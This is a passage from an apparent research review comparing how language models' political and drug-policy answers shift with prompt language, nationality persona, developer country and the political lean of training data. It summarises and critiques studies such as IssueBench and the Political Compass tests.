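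For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose that option. If p is the model's probability for an option, q is the country's share and m is the average of the two, the score for one question is

Similarity = 1 − √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

where Σ means adding up over the options. (The choice of base 2 for the logarithms makes the score run from 0 to 1.) The researchers then averaged the score over all the questions that people in that country had answered.

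Suppose 60% of a country's people want cannabis to stay illegal and 40% want it legal. A model that gives those two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% scores 1. A model that gives 90% to "illegal" favours the majority's answer but scores only about 0.70, because it overstates how much people agree.

When the prompt named no country, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The researchers then asked how someone from each of six countries would respond, and the answers became most similar to opinion in the country named. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about how opinion differs between countries.

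The model also overstated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults by more than 40 percentage points. About 31% of Russians called it morally unacceptable, as did about 31% of Americans. The model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer. In the Russian case it gave "acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. The model justified its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

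The same could easily happen with questions about drug policy. A model trained on text about Japan's severe drug penalties might answer for a Japanese citizen as though hardly anyone in Japan disagreed with them. But Durmus and colleagues report no result on drug policy, and their model dates from 2023, so newer models may do better or worse.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested many more countries. They gave the 62 propositions of the Political Compass test to 15 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In one condition, they wrote the prompts in English and began each with a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen", covering the 50 most populous countries. In another, they translated the test into the 33 official languages of those countries and mentioned no nationality. In a third, they did both. The models had to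 choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers used the most common answer from up to five tries.

Each completed test gives a position (x, y), where x is the economic score and y the social score, both from −10 to 10. For each model and condition, the researchers found the average position (x̄, ȳ) and measured how far each result lay from it:

Distance = √[(x − x̄)² + (y − ȳ)²]

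The mean distance, which measures how widely a model's results scatter, was 1.24 when the nationality changed, 3.15 when the language changed and 3.00 when both did. The study did not measure real opinion in any country, so a large distance does not show that a model came closer to it.

A small distance can also be a failing, because the model may be understating the differences between countries. Many propositions on the social axis concern moral subjects such as abortion, religion and sex. Gemma-2 2B, the steadiest model, put an American citizen at −2.87 on that axis and an Afghan citizen at −2.67, though Afghans and Americans probably differ more than that on moral questions. Its social scores for all 50 nationalities lay between −3.64 and −2.00. GPT-4o separated nationalities much more, with a Canadian at −5.59 and a Saudi at 0.62. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more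 because they follow the prompt better.

The test in this study includes a proposition on marijuana possession. The appendix reports only how often models gave a valid answer to it across the languages, which was 82.6%, or 409 of the 495 combinations of 15 models and 33 languages. The rates for all 62 propositions fell between 80% and 86%, so the models did not avoid the marijuana question in particular. Helwe and colleagues do not report how the models answered it for any country, but their code is public, so a researcher could run the proposition again for every nationality.

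### Asking in another language

Helwe and colleagues conclude from the gap between 1.24 and 3.15 that language affects models more than nationality does. Some of that gap seems to come from faults in the test. In Thai, the models answered "strongly disagree" to every proposition, including that marijuana possession should not be a crime and that the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes. Someone who looked only at the marijuana answer would conclude that asking in Thai makes models strict about drugs. The researchers suspect that inaccurate translation may be responsible.

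The scores in other languages suggest that the problem goes beyond Thai. This table gives the social scores of GPT-4o-mini, where negative numbers are libertarian and positive ones authoritarian:

| Country and language | As a citizen, asked in English | Asked in the language, no nationality |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | −6.21 | −6.51 |
| France, French | −6.41 | −5.69 |
| Germany, German | −6.46 | +4.41 |
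| Japan, Japanese | −5.64 | −3.69 |
| China, Chinese | −3.74 | +4.31 |
| Thailand, Thai | −5.54 | −4.36 |

The model scores as strongly libertarian in French and firmly authoritarian in German, and its German and Chinese scores are almost identical. Differences in European opinion can't plausibly explain this pattern. The German scores of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma-2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B also lie between 4.36 and 4.46, with economic scores close to zero. The Thai result was −4.36 with an economic score of zero, so the German result is nearly the same with the sign reversed. The models may well have chosen the same option for almost every item in German too, perhaps because of how the software translated the options.

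Gemma-2 2B has exactly the same pair of scores in Urdu, French, Indonesian and Korean, which suggests the same kind of problem. Results like these add to the average distance for language without measuring opinion. Language may still matter more than nationality, but 3.15 is not a reliable measure of how much.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. They had the models write whole passages, which avoided the difficulty with answer options. Drug policy isn't one of the topics. The closest is crime, for which the prompts are about "security measures" and mention policing, community programmes, technology, rehabilitation and youth.

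They call each combination of a model, a language and a topic a cell, and for each cell they locate a "neutral point". For one model writing about crime in Japanese, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes ten passages in favour of security measures, ten against and ten from neutral requests. Every passage has a different prompt. In English, one of the prompts in favour could be "Write a news article about crime prevention focusing on policing, supporting security measures."
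2. An embedding model, which is software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts each passage into such a list.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against. It then gives each neutral passage a score between −1, for one that closely resembles the passages against, and +1, for one that closely resembles those in favour.
4. The researchers do this with three different embedding models, put the results on a common scale and average them. The average over the ten neutral passages is the neutral point.

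The classifier computes its score as s = 2σ(β · x) − 1, where x is the passage's list of numbers, β is the classifier's list of learned weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A passage scores 0 if the classifier rates it as equally similar to both sides.

The classifier learns only from passages in the same cell, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as, for example, a neutral Japanese text about crime. Human readers partly confirmed the scores. Three raters judged passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and their ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's at 0.31 to 0.37. The two English raters correlated with each other at 0.64. Agreement was better for topic averages, which are closer to what the study relies on.

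The researchers then divided the variance of the neutral scores, a measure of how much they differ, among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |

The study's main figures come from excluding the first row and treating the rest, about 12% of the total, as the systematic part. Language terms make up 62% of that part and model terms 12%, hence the claim that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model.

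The claim is correct, but both effects are small compared with the differences within a cell. Those differences came almost entirely from the prompts. The share of variation within cells hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from how five of the models choose their words. The ten prompts in a cell differ in content as well as phrasing. For example, one may ask for a news article about policing and another for a report on rehabilitation. But the aspect of the topic, the type of text and the word that sets the perspective together explained only 6% of the variation within cells.

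If answers about cannabis vary as they do on these topics, rewording a question in the same language will often change the answer more than the typical answer changes between languages. A study of drug policy would therefore need many versions of each question to attribute a difference in answers to the language.

The effect of language also depended almost entirely on the topic. On crime, the neutral passages leaned furthest towards security measures in Russian (+0.39), Chinese (+0.32), Spanish (+0.31) and Japanese (+0.29), and furthest the other way in Swahili (−0.63) and Turkish (−0.39). English scored −0.14. These scores are averaged over the 11 models and are relative to the average for the topic. Spanish scored almost the same as Chinese and Japanese, so the scores are weak evidence of a link to strict drug laws. On democracy, Japanese had the lowest score of any language and Arabic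 the highest. The same language can make models stricter on one topic and less strict on another, so the crime scores don't predict how models would answer a question about cannabis.

The pattern across languages was similar in every model. When the researchers predicted each model's results from the average of the other ten, the predictions had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the actual results. The models may have learned similar associations with each language. The similarity may also come from the translations, because every model received the same phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once for each language. If a phrase in Turkish sounds harsher than its English original, all 11 models will respond to the harsher phrase.

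The researchers estimated how much the choice of translation could matter by comparing prompts that differ in one near-synonym, such as "about" and "regarding". After they corrected for random variation, changing that word moved the neutral point by 0.163, changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model moved it by 0.085. A different translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than one synonym does to explain the whole effect of language. This is possible, because a translation changes every word of the prompt. The check on the translations also flagged more phrases in Swahili than in any other language, so the extreme Swahili score on crime is especially doubtful.

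### Does a language bring national opinion with it?

If a cultural prior explains these shifts, asking in a language should move the answers towards the views of its speakers. Durmus and colleagues found no such movement in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Their model's answers to questions in Russian were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

A model that can report a country's majority opinion may not give that opinion when asked in the country's language. The researchers asked the model whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said that the government should, as did 57% of Turkish respondents. When they asked in Turkish without naming a country, the model defended free speech.

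For 11 of their topics, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points in the 16 languages with World Values Survey answers from speakers of those languages. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They also checked whether the languages clustered into the civilisations defined by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and found a match no better than chance. The most similar pair was Spanish and Russian, followed by German and Portuguese, then Hindi and Swahili.

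This counts against a strong cultural prior but doesn't rule out a moderate one. With only 16 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant in a single test, and with 11 it must be higher. Many languages are also spoken in several countries. Portuguese is spoken in Brazil, Angola and Mozambique as well as Portugal, so a question about drugs in Portuguese is only weak evidence that the user lives under Portugal's unusual law. Japanese is much more closely tied to one country, so it would be a better language for testing whether a cultural prior affects answers about drugs.

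The neutral point also misses any change that moves a model's opposing, neutral and supportive passages together, because it measures only where the neutral passage falls between the other two. For example, on a scale from 0 (a total ban on cannabis) to 100 (unrestricted sale), a model's English passages might average 10 when arguing against legal cannabis, 50 when neutral and 90 when arguing for it. In Japanese, the averages might be 0, 30 and 60. The neutral text is halfway between the two sides in both languages, so the neutral points would be equal, even though the Japanese neutral text would be 20 points closer to a ban. A cultural prior could plausibly have this effect, since a writer who expects a disapproving audience may tone down even the case for legalisation.

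Models have learned to associate countries with particular opinions, and these associations affect their answers when a prompt names a country or a nationality. There is much weaker evidence that changing only the language has this effect. Changing the language clearly changes what models write, but translation errors and chance associations between words could explain much of the difference.

The Umeå study provides limited evidence about how the language of a question affects answers about drugs. Its questionnaire was in Swedish, but GPT-4's ratings did not reflect some attitudes that the researchers associate with Sweden. Snus, a tobacco product placed under the lip, is popular in Sweden, while most other EU countries prohibit its sale. The students rated it the least harmful of the 28 substances, and GPT-4 rated it more harmful than they did. The students also rated LSD and magic mushrooms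 as more harmful than GPT-4 did, which Näslund and colleagues think may reflect Sweden's strict laws and attitudes. The researchers did not give GPT-4 the questionnaire in English, so we can't tell whether asking in Swedish had already brought its ratings closer to the students'.

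## Comparing models made in different countries

American and Chinese models usually answer the same political question in much the same way. The exceptions are large, and the largest concern China's government. Drugs come up in two of the studies behind this finding. One includes marijuana legalisation among 212 issues, and in the other, models wrote about China's role in the fentanyl trade.

### Ten models writing about 212 issues

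*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) measured the stance models take when asked to write an essay, a blog post or a song about a political issue. It took 212 issues, including "the legalization of marijuana", and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million prompts that people had typed into chatbots. The tests combined each issue with 1,000 of the templates, so each model received 1,000 neutral requests to write about marijuana legalisation, 1,000 that called it a good idea and 1,000 that called it a bad one, all in English.

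Llama 3.1 70B, one of the ten models tested, scored every text, including its own. The scale ran from 1 (only favourable) to 5 (only unfavourable), with 3 for a neutral or balanced text and a separate label for refusals. The model sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

To compare two models on an issue, the researchers took the share of each model's texts that received each score and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. This is the quantity under the square root in the similarity score of Durmus and colleagues. It is 0 if the two models' shares are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. The numbers in between are hard to interpret, so it helps to imagine two models that write only for or against an issue:

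| First model's texts in favour | Second model's texts in favour | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 88% | 12% | 0.47 |

Six of the ten models were American and four were Chinese (three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek-V3). Averaged over the 212 issues with neutral wording, the divergence between any two models was below 0.03. The two models that diverged most, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, were both Chinese.

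DeepSeek-V3 differed most from the other models, followed by the American Grok-3-mini. The researchers tested these two in July 2025, eight months after the others, and with different sampling settings. The later date or the different settings may explain part of the difference.

Röttger and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity, which slightly overstates it. As the table shows, a divergence of 0.03 can mean that 60% of one model's texts favour a policy and 40% of the other's do. An average can also hide a few large gaps. Two models could take completely opposite positions on six of the 212 issues, agree perfectly on the other 206, and still have an average divergence below 0.03.

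The researchers therefore looked for the issues on which models differed most, and found very few with a clear difference. The two largest differences were on internet restrictions in China and China's political system. Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutral texts about internet restrictions, while the other models were mostly critical. Qwen and DeepSeek wrote favourably about the political system more often than not, and almost never critically.

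Röttger and colleagues don't discuss marijuana separately. But so few issues divided the models that a wide gap between the American and Chinese models on marijuana is unlikely, at least in English and for models of that generation. This agrees with Opper's poll on cannabis worldwide, in which four of the seven American models and four of the seven Chinese models chose legal recreational use. Röttger and colleagues' dataset is public, so researchers could run its marijuana prompts on current models fairly cheaply.

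The study also suggests that a country's laws don't reliably predict what its models write. The researchers compared the largest model of each family with American voters on 20 issues. All six models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, wrote overwhelmingly in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, which China doesn't recognise. All six also leaned clearly against the death penalty, which China uses. Democratic voters were almost evenly divided on it. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. A Chinese model that writes in favour of legal cannabis, despite China's ban, would fit this pattern.

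### Chinese models with American survey answers

IssueBench compares models with each other and with American voters, so it can't show whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese opinion. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and comparing their answers with those of people in both countries.

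The first questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on subjects such as care, loyalty and purity. The second consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey that ask how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). About 2,800 Chinese and 2,400 American respondents had answered these questions. Those discussed in the paper cover topics including abortion, divorce, casual sex and the death penalty, but not drug use.

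Some people, and some models, give high ratings to everything. To remove that habit, the researchers rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero. They then calculated how closely a model's ratings a₁, a₂, … followed a person's ratings b₁, b₂, …:

Similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

With answers rescaled this way, the formula gives the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the model and the person rank the actions in the same order with the same relative spacing, 0 if their ratings are unrelated, and −1 if their ratings are exactly opposed.

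All 20 models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than similarity to American ones. The developer's country changed that gap by only 0.03, from about 0.315 for American models to 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that the developer's country changed the gap.

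The World Values Survey comparison excludes five models because each refused at least one question on all 20 tries. Three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese. That left only 15 models from two countries, so the small effect of developer country could easily change with a different selection. The reported p-values don't reflect this uncertainty, because the analysis treats every pairing of a model with a respondent as a separate observation. The overall lean towards American answers is much less likely to change with the selection, since every model showed it.

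On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a model could appear closer to Americans just by giving typical Chinese answers. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

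The models differed from Chinese respondents on some questions about private conduct. Like American respondents, they rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and parents beating their children as less justifiable. Chinese models on average rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. If attitudes to drug use follow the same pattern, we would expect Chinese models to be more tolerant of it than the Chinese public. They may not, because someone can regard casual sex as a private matter and drug use as a danger to others. Someone can also consider drug use justifiable without believing that selling drugs should be legal.

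Haslett and colleagues speculate that the causes may be the amount of English text on the web, training methods that stress harmlessness, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

The researchers also varied the prompt in an analysis of 17 models on World Values Survey questions. Asking in a respondent's language raised similarity by 0.042, assigning the model the respondent's nationality raised it by 0.038, and choosing a model from the respondent's country raised it by 0.008. A Chinese user who wants answers closer to Chinese opinion would gain about five times as much by writing in Chinese as by switching to a Chinese model, though neither step would make the answers fully match Chinese opinion.

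Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also found that answers grouped more by language than by model. The 11-model, 16-language study found the same for written passages.

### Fentanyl, Tibet and the Uyghurs

The developer's country is more likely to matter in a study that focuses on China and the United States. For *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) collected about 13,400 news articles, American ones that mention China and Chinese ones that mention the United States. They grouped the articles by subject and chose 60 issues, 30 about each country. They had two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3) write about every issue in English and Chinese,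 using 100 of the IssueBench templates and the same five-point scale.

One issue was "China's role in the global fentanyl trade". It had the third-highest divergence by developer country of all 60:

| Issue | Divergence by developer country | Divergence by prompt language |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| China's role in the global fentanyl trade | 0.193 | 0.185 |
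| Censorship in China's entertainment industry | 0.131 | 0.120 |
| The US approach to pandemics | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| The US approach to gun violence | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| China's policies for a declining population | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| China's approach to the COVID-19 pandemic | 0.021 | 0.229 |

The fentanyl figure is large, about what you would get from two hypothetical models if one wrote favourably 75% of the time and the other 25%. Lim and Röttger don't say which country's models were more favourable to China on fentanyl. On the Uyghurs, Tibet, censorship and cyber-espionage, the Chinese models were more favourable or neutral and the American models more critical, so the same is likely for fentanyl.

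The prompt is about whether China is to blame for a drug trade. A model can support or oppose decriminalisation in Canada whether it defends or condemns China's record on fentanyl. The result shows that models from different countries can differ on a subject involving drugs, but it does not measure their stance on drug law.

The table also shows why one sensitive topic can't represent all the others. Excluding the Uyghurs and Tibet, the average divergence by developer country is about 0.057 for issues concerning China and 0.058 for issues concerning the United States. Even these averages probably overstate the usual gap between American and Chinese models, because the issues come from each country's news coverage of the other, which tends to focus on disputes.

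A simple count of critical texts shows how much the language matters. These are the shares of each model's texts about the China issues that were mostly or only unfavourable:

| Model | Developer country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 | China | 27.1% | 10.8% |

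In English, DeepSeek-V3 was critical about as often as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini was much closer to DeepSeek-V3 than to Llama, the other American model. Someone who compared an American model in English with a Chinese model in Chinese would find a wide gap and might attribute all of it to the developers, even though the language would cause much of it.

Newer models still show the effect of language. *Model Audit* compared answers in the two languages from commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model tended to be more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when the question was in Chinese.

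### Political figures and the models of other regions

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, make the broadest claim that models differ by origin. They tested 19 models, including three from Russia, two from France and one each from Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They asked each model about 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports.

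The researchers first asked a model to describe a person, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave the description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had also labelled each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. The average rating for each label showed which positions each model tended to favour.

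This approach avoids direct questions about opinions, which can produce erratic answers. Its weakness is that each model grades its own text. If a Russian model and an American model wrote identical descriptions but the Russian model graded more generously, its higher score would look like a more favorable opinion of the person.

The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were less favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. But there were only two, Jais and Silma, and both were fairly small. The regional averages also combine whichever languages each model supports, so part of the difference may come from Arabic.

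The researchers also compared Chinese models asked in Chinese with American models asked in English. The people the American models rated more highly were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mostly to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and developer country, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a compound effect.

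European models don't form a clear group in these results. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was among the most progressive when asked in French or Spanish. Google's Gemini, an American model, was also near the progressive end. Buyl and colleagues also found that American models differed significantly in progressive values, and that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users in China. One model is therefore a poor representative of its country, and the Opper cannabis poll had only Mistral's vote to represent France.

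Buyl and colleagues and Haslett and colleagues disagree much less than their titles suggest, because they asked about different subjects. One title says that models reflect their creators, and the other says that Chinese models think like Americans. A model could easily follow the official line on a Hong Kong opposition leader, because that question concerns the authority of the Chinese state, and still give an American answer about divorce.

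### Does the home government explain the gaps?

These results suggest that the developer's country matters mainly on subjects that are politically sensitive for its government. The two most divisive issues in IssueBench fit this explanation, as do the topics of the Uyghurs and Tibet in Lim and Röttger's study. DeepSeek-R1's result in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) fits too. It had the highest average bias score of six models, which the paper attributes to ready-made nationalistic replies to prompts about China. A few such replies can raise a model's average even if it answers everything else much as American models do.

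All three DeepSeek models in that comparison scored higher than the three American models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the DeepSeek models was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had further trained by distillation, so it could be classed as either Chinese or American, depending on the definition.

Other results don't fit so well, and they show that a subject can be sensitive without dividing models by origin. China's handling of COVID-19 is surely sensitive for its government, but the American and Chinese models hardly differed on it (0.021), while changing the language made a large difference (0.229). The pattern was the same for China's drive for technological self-reliance, with differences of 0.010 by developer country and 0.211 by language. On these subjects, the American and Chinese models apparently both became more favourable in Chinese.

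Models can also differ on subjects that are not sensitive for the developer's own government. Divergence by developer country was 0.099 for the US approach to pandemics and 0.089 for the US response to Boeing's safety failures. Chinese models were generally more critical on US issues, so some of the gap may come from rivalry between China and the United States. Chinese news coverage of American failures could produce this gap even if no one intended to protect the Chinese state. If so, Chinese models might also judge American drug policy more harshly than the same policy in a neutral country such as Uruguay.

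*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, reports an experiment that asked models about human rights, political opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some Chinese models often stopped answering about the country in the question and recited China's official positions, even when the question didn't mention China. The subject seems to have triggered these replies, whatever the country. CEIAS attributes them to China's rules on AI-generated content.

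Questions about drug policy can also touch on other subjects. A prompt about whether Thailand should license cannabis shops is mostly about health, crime and trade. A prompt about whether the Philippines' killings of drug suspects violated human rights uses language that might trigger an official reply from a Chinese model. A researcher who used only the second prompt could mistake a reaction to human-rights language for a position on drugs.

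American models may defer to foreign governments too. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey (reported in Fortune, 2026). American models sometimes behaved as though those restrictions applied to users elsewhere. If they did the same with drugs, an American model might soften its criticism of Saudi drug law even for a user in Canada. American and Saudi models would then give more similar answers because of the country named in the question.

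### Whether drug policy is a sensitive subject

Our expectations of Chinese models on drug policy should depend on how sensitive the subject is in China, and there are good arguments both that it is sensitive and that it isn't.

Drug policy may be a sensitive subject in China partly because of the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century, when Britain fought to keep China's market open to its merchants, including those who sold opium. Official Chinese accounts of the nation's modern humiliation begin with these wars, so an argument for legal drugs can sound like an argument about national weakness. Fentanyl is also part of a current dispute, since the United States cited China's part in the trade as a reason for tariffs in 2025. Lim and Röttger's study found high divergence on fentanyl, which we would expect if models treat that dispute as a matter of state.

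On the other hand, supporting legal cannabis doesn't challenge the Communist Party's right to govern or China's territorial claims, unlike supporting independence for Tibet. Chinese internet users argued openly about sealing the records of people caught using drugs, which suggests that the government tolerates some debate on the subject. But most of the anger in that debate was apparently directed at leniency, so it doesn't show that people could campaign as freely for legalisation. The Chinese models in Opper's cannabis poll all chose a more liberal policy than China's own, but the poll asked about the whole world, so it didn't test how they would respond if they had to criticise Chinese law.

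A low refusal rate shows that a model will write about a subject, but not that its answer will be free of official influence. In Lim and Röttger's study, the Chinese models refused only 1.3% of prompts about fentanyl, compared with 2.5% for the American models. The Chinese models refused 20.8% of prompts about Chinese foreign surveillance and 14.3% of those about cyber-espionage, but only 3.0% of those about the Uyghurs, the issue on which their stance differed most from that of the American models.

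Drug policy is more than one subject, so the two arguments may both be right. China's conduct in the fentanyl trade appears to be sensitive, Chinese drug law may be, and cannabis law in Canada probably isn't. A researcher could test this by asking American and Chinese models three questions, each in both languages:

| Question | Expected gap if sensitivity to the home government is the cause |
|---|---|
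| Should Canada keep cannabis legal? | Small |
| Should China stop detaining people for using drugs? | Larger |
| Has the Chinese government done enough to stop fentanyl exports? | Largest |

Equal gaps on all three would count against the explanation and suggest a general difference in attitudes to drugs. The researcher would also need to ask American models the matching questions about the United States, since their answers may defend the US government's record in the same way.

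There is a stronger case that drug policy is politically sensitive in Singapore. The country executes people for drug trafficking, and its ministers defend the policy against foreign criticism, so a question about drug penalties there is partly a question about the government's legitimacy. But the government argues its case publicly in English, so a Singaporean model could learn both that case and the foreign criticism from the same kind of English text that American developers use, and might then answer much as an American model does.

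Russian law bans "propaganda" for drugs and prohibits treating addiction with methadone, a standard treatment in many countries. A Russian developer could therefore have legal reasons to avoid favourable answers about harm reduction, even if the government cares far less about drug policy than about the war in Ukraine. If so, Russian and American models might differ on methadone, which American models can recommend freely, but differ little or not at all on whether Canada should sell cannabis.

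Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models, including Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT but none from Singapore or Japan. A Japanese model would be a useful comparison because Japan punishes cannabis use, as China does, but has no comparable system of political censorship. If Japanese and Chinese models both opposed legal cannabis more than American ones did, state control of political speech would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

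## Evidence from training data

Training data can explain why answers about drugs differ between countries only if the training text treats drugs differently across languages or developers, and if models learn that difference and keep it through post-training. Several experiments show that models learn political slant from text. But no study seems to have measured what any training corpus contains about drug policy, so most of the evidence here concerns politics in general.

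### How corpora could differ on drugs

Developers use different mixes of languages, but the effect of the mix depends on how far a model keeps its languages apart. Suppose that among passages that take a side on cannabis, 70% of the English ones and 10% of the Chinese ones support legalisation. One developer trains on 90% English and 10% Chinese text, and another on equal amounts. If each model simply reproduces the balance of its text, its support for legalisation will be:

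| | 90% English model | 50% English model |
|---|---|---|
| Languages kept apart, asked in English | 70% | 70% |
| Languages kept apart, asked in Chinese | 10% | 10% |
| Languages pooled, asked in either | 64% | 40% |

If models kept what they learned in each language separate, their answers would differ by prompt language but not by developer. If they combined what they learned across languages, answers would instead differ only by developer. Real models fall somewhere in between. Studies of American and Chinese models have mostly found that language matters more than developer, which suggests that models keep information from different languages fairly separate, and perhaps also that developers' training data is similar.

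Publishing laws can also change the balance. Russia's ban on drug "propaganda" presumably keeps some favourable writing about drugs off Russian websites. This affects American companies that train on Russian text as much as Russian companies, so the ban would mainly make answers differ by prompt language. It can't remove all favourable writing in Russian, because people outside Russia also write in the language.

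There is a lot of advocacy and research in English, and much of it comes from places that have loosened their laws. The studies that Mohebbian and colleagues found, for example, were mostly North American. Developers in many countries train on English text, so a Chinese or French model may learn the arguments about cannabis largely from North Americans. That would explain why the Chinese models in Opper's cannabis poll cited the Americas and never mentioned China, although nobody has tested this explanation.

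English text also includes arguments for strict drug laws. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models. Singapore's outlets, all of which the researchers class as government-controlled, supplied 4.61 million English pages, almost twice as many as China's 2.35 million. A developer anywhere who uses FineWeb is therefore training on a large amount of Singaporean state media, though the count covers every subject and doesn't show how many pages defend Singapore's drug laws.

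### The political balance of open corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind three open models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, Falcon 2 from the United Arab Emirates, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other corpora, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text.

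Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used the label from Google's Gemma.

| Data | Purpose | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
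| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example replies | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Ranked pairs of replies | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. The true imbalance may be larger, because the two models used to classify the documents missed more left-leaning articles in a test on news articles that people had already labelled. They identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

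"Left" has an American meaning here. The labelling models' instructions defined it by Democratic viewpoints and gave phrases such as "pro-choice" and "corporate welfare" as clues. An article that defends a drug ban as part of a welfare state, as a Swede might, doesn't fit well as either "left" or "right" under those instructions.

To compare the text with the models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

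Stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society" (civil rights, gender equality and so on) and 641 opposed it, which gives +0.52. On "law and order", 705 supported and 919 opposed, which gives −0.13.

The models answered 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, 2,160 times each across different wordings and repeated tries. A model's stances on the eight policies correlated with those expressed in its training text at 0.88 on average. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

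These correlations are weaker evidence about national differences than they appear, partly because each is based on only eight data points. The four pretraining corpora are also very similar to one another (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. The study shows that models and English web text lean the same way on the same issues. To explain why two countries' models differ, researchers would need corpora that differ from each other and models whose answers differ in the same way.

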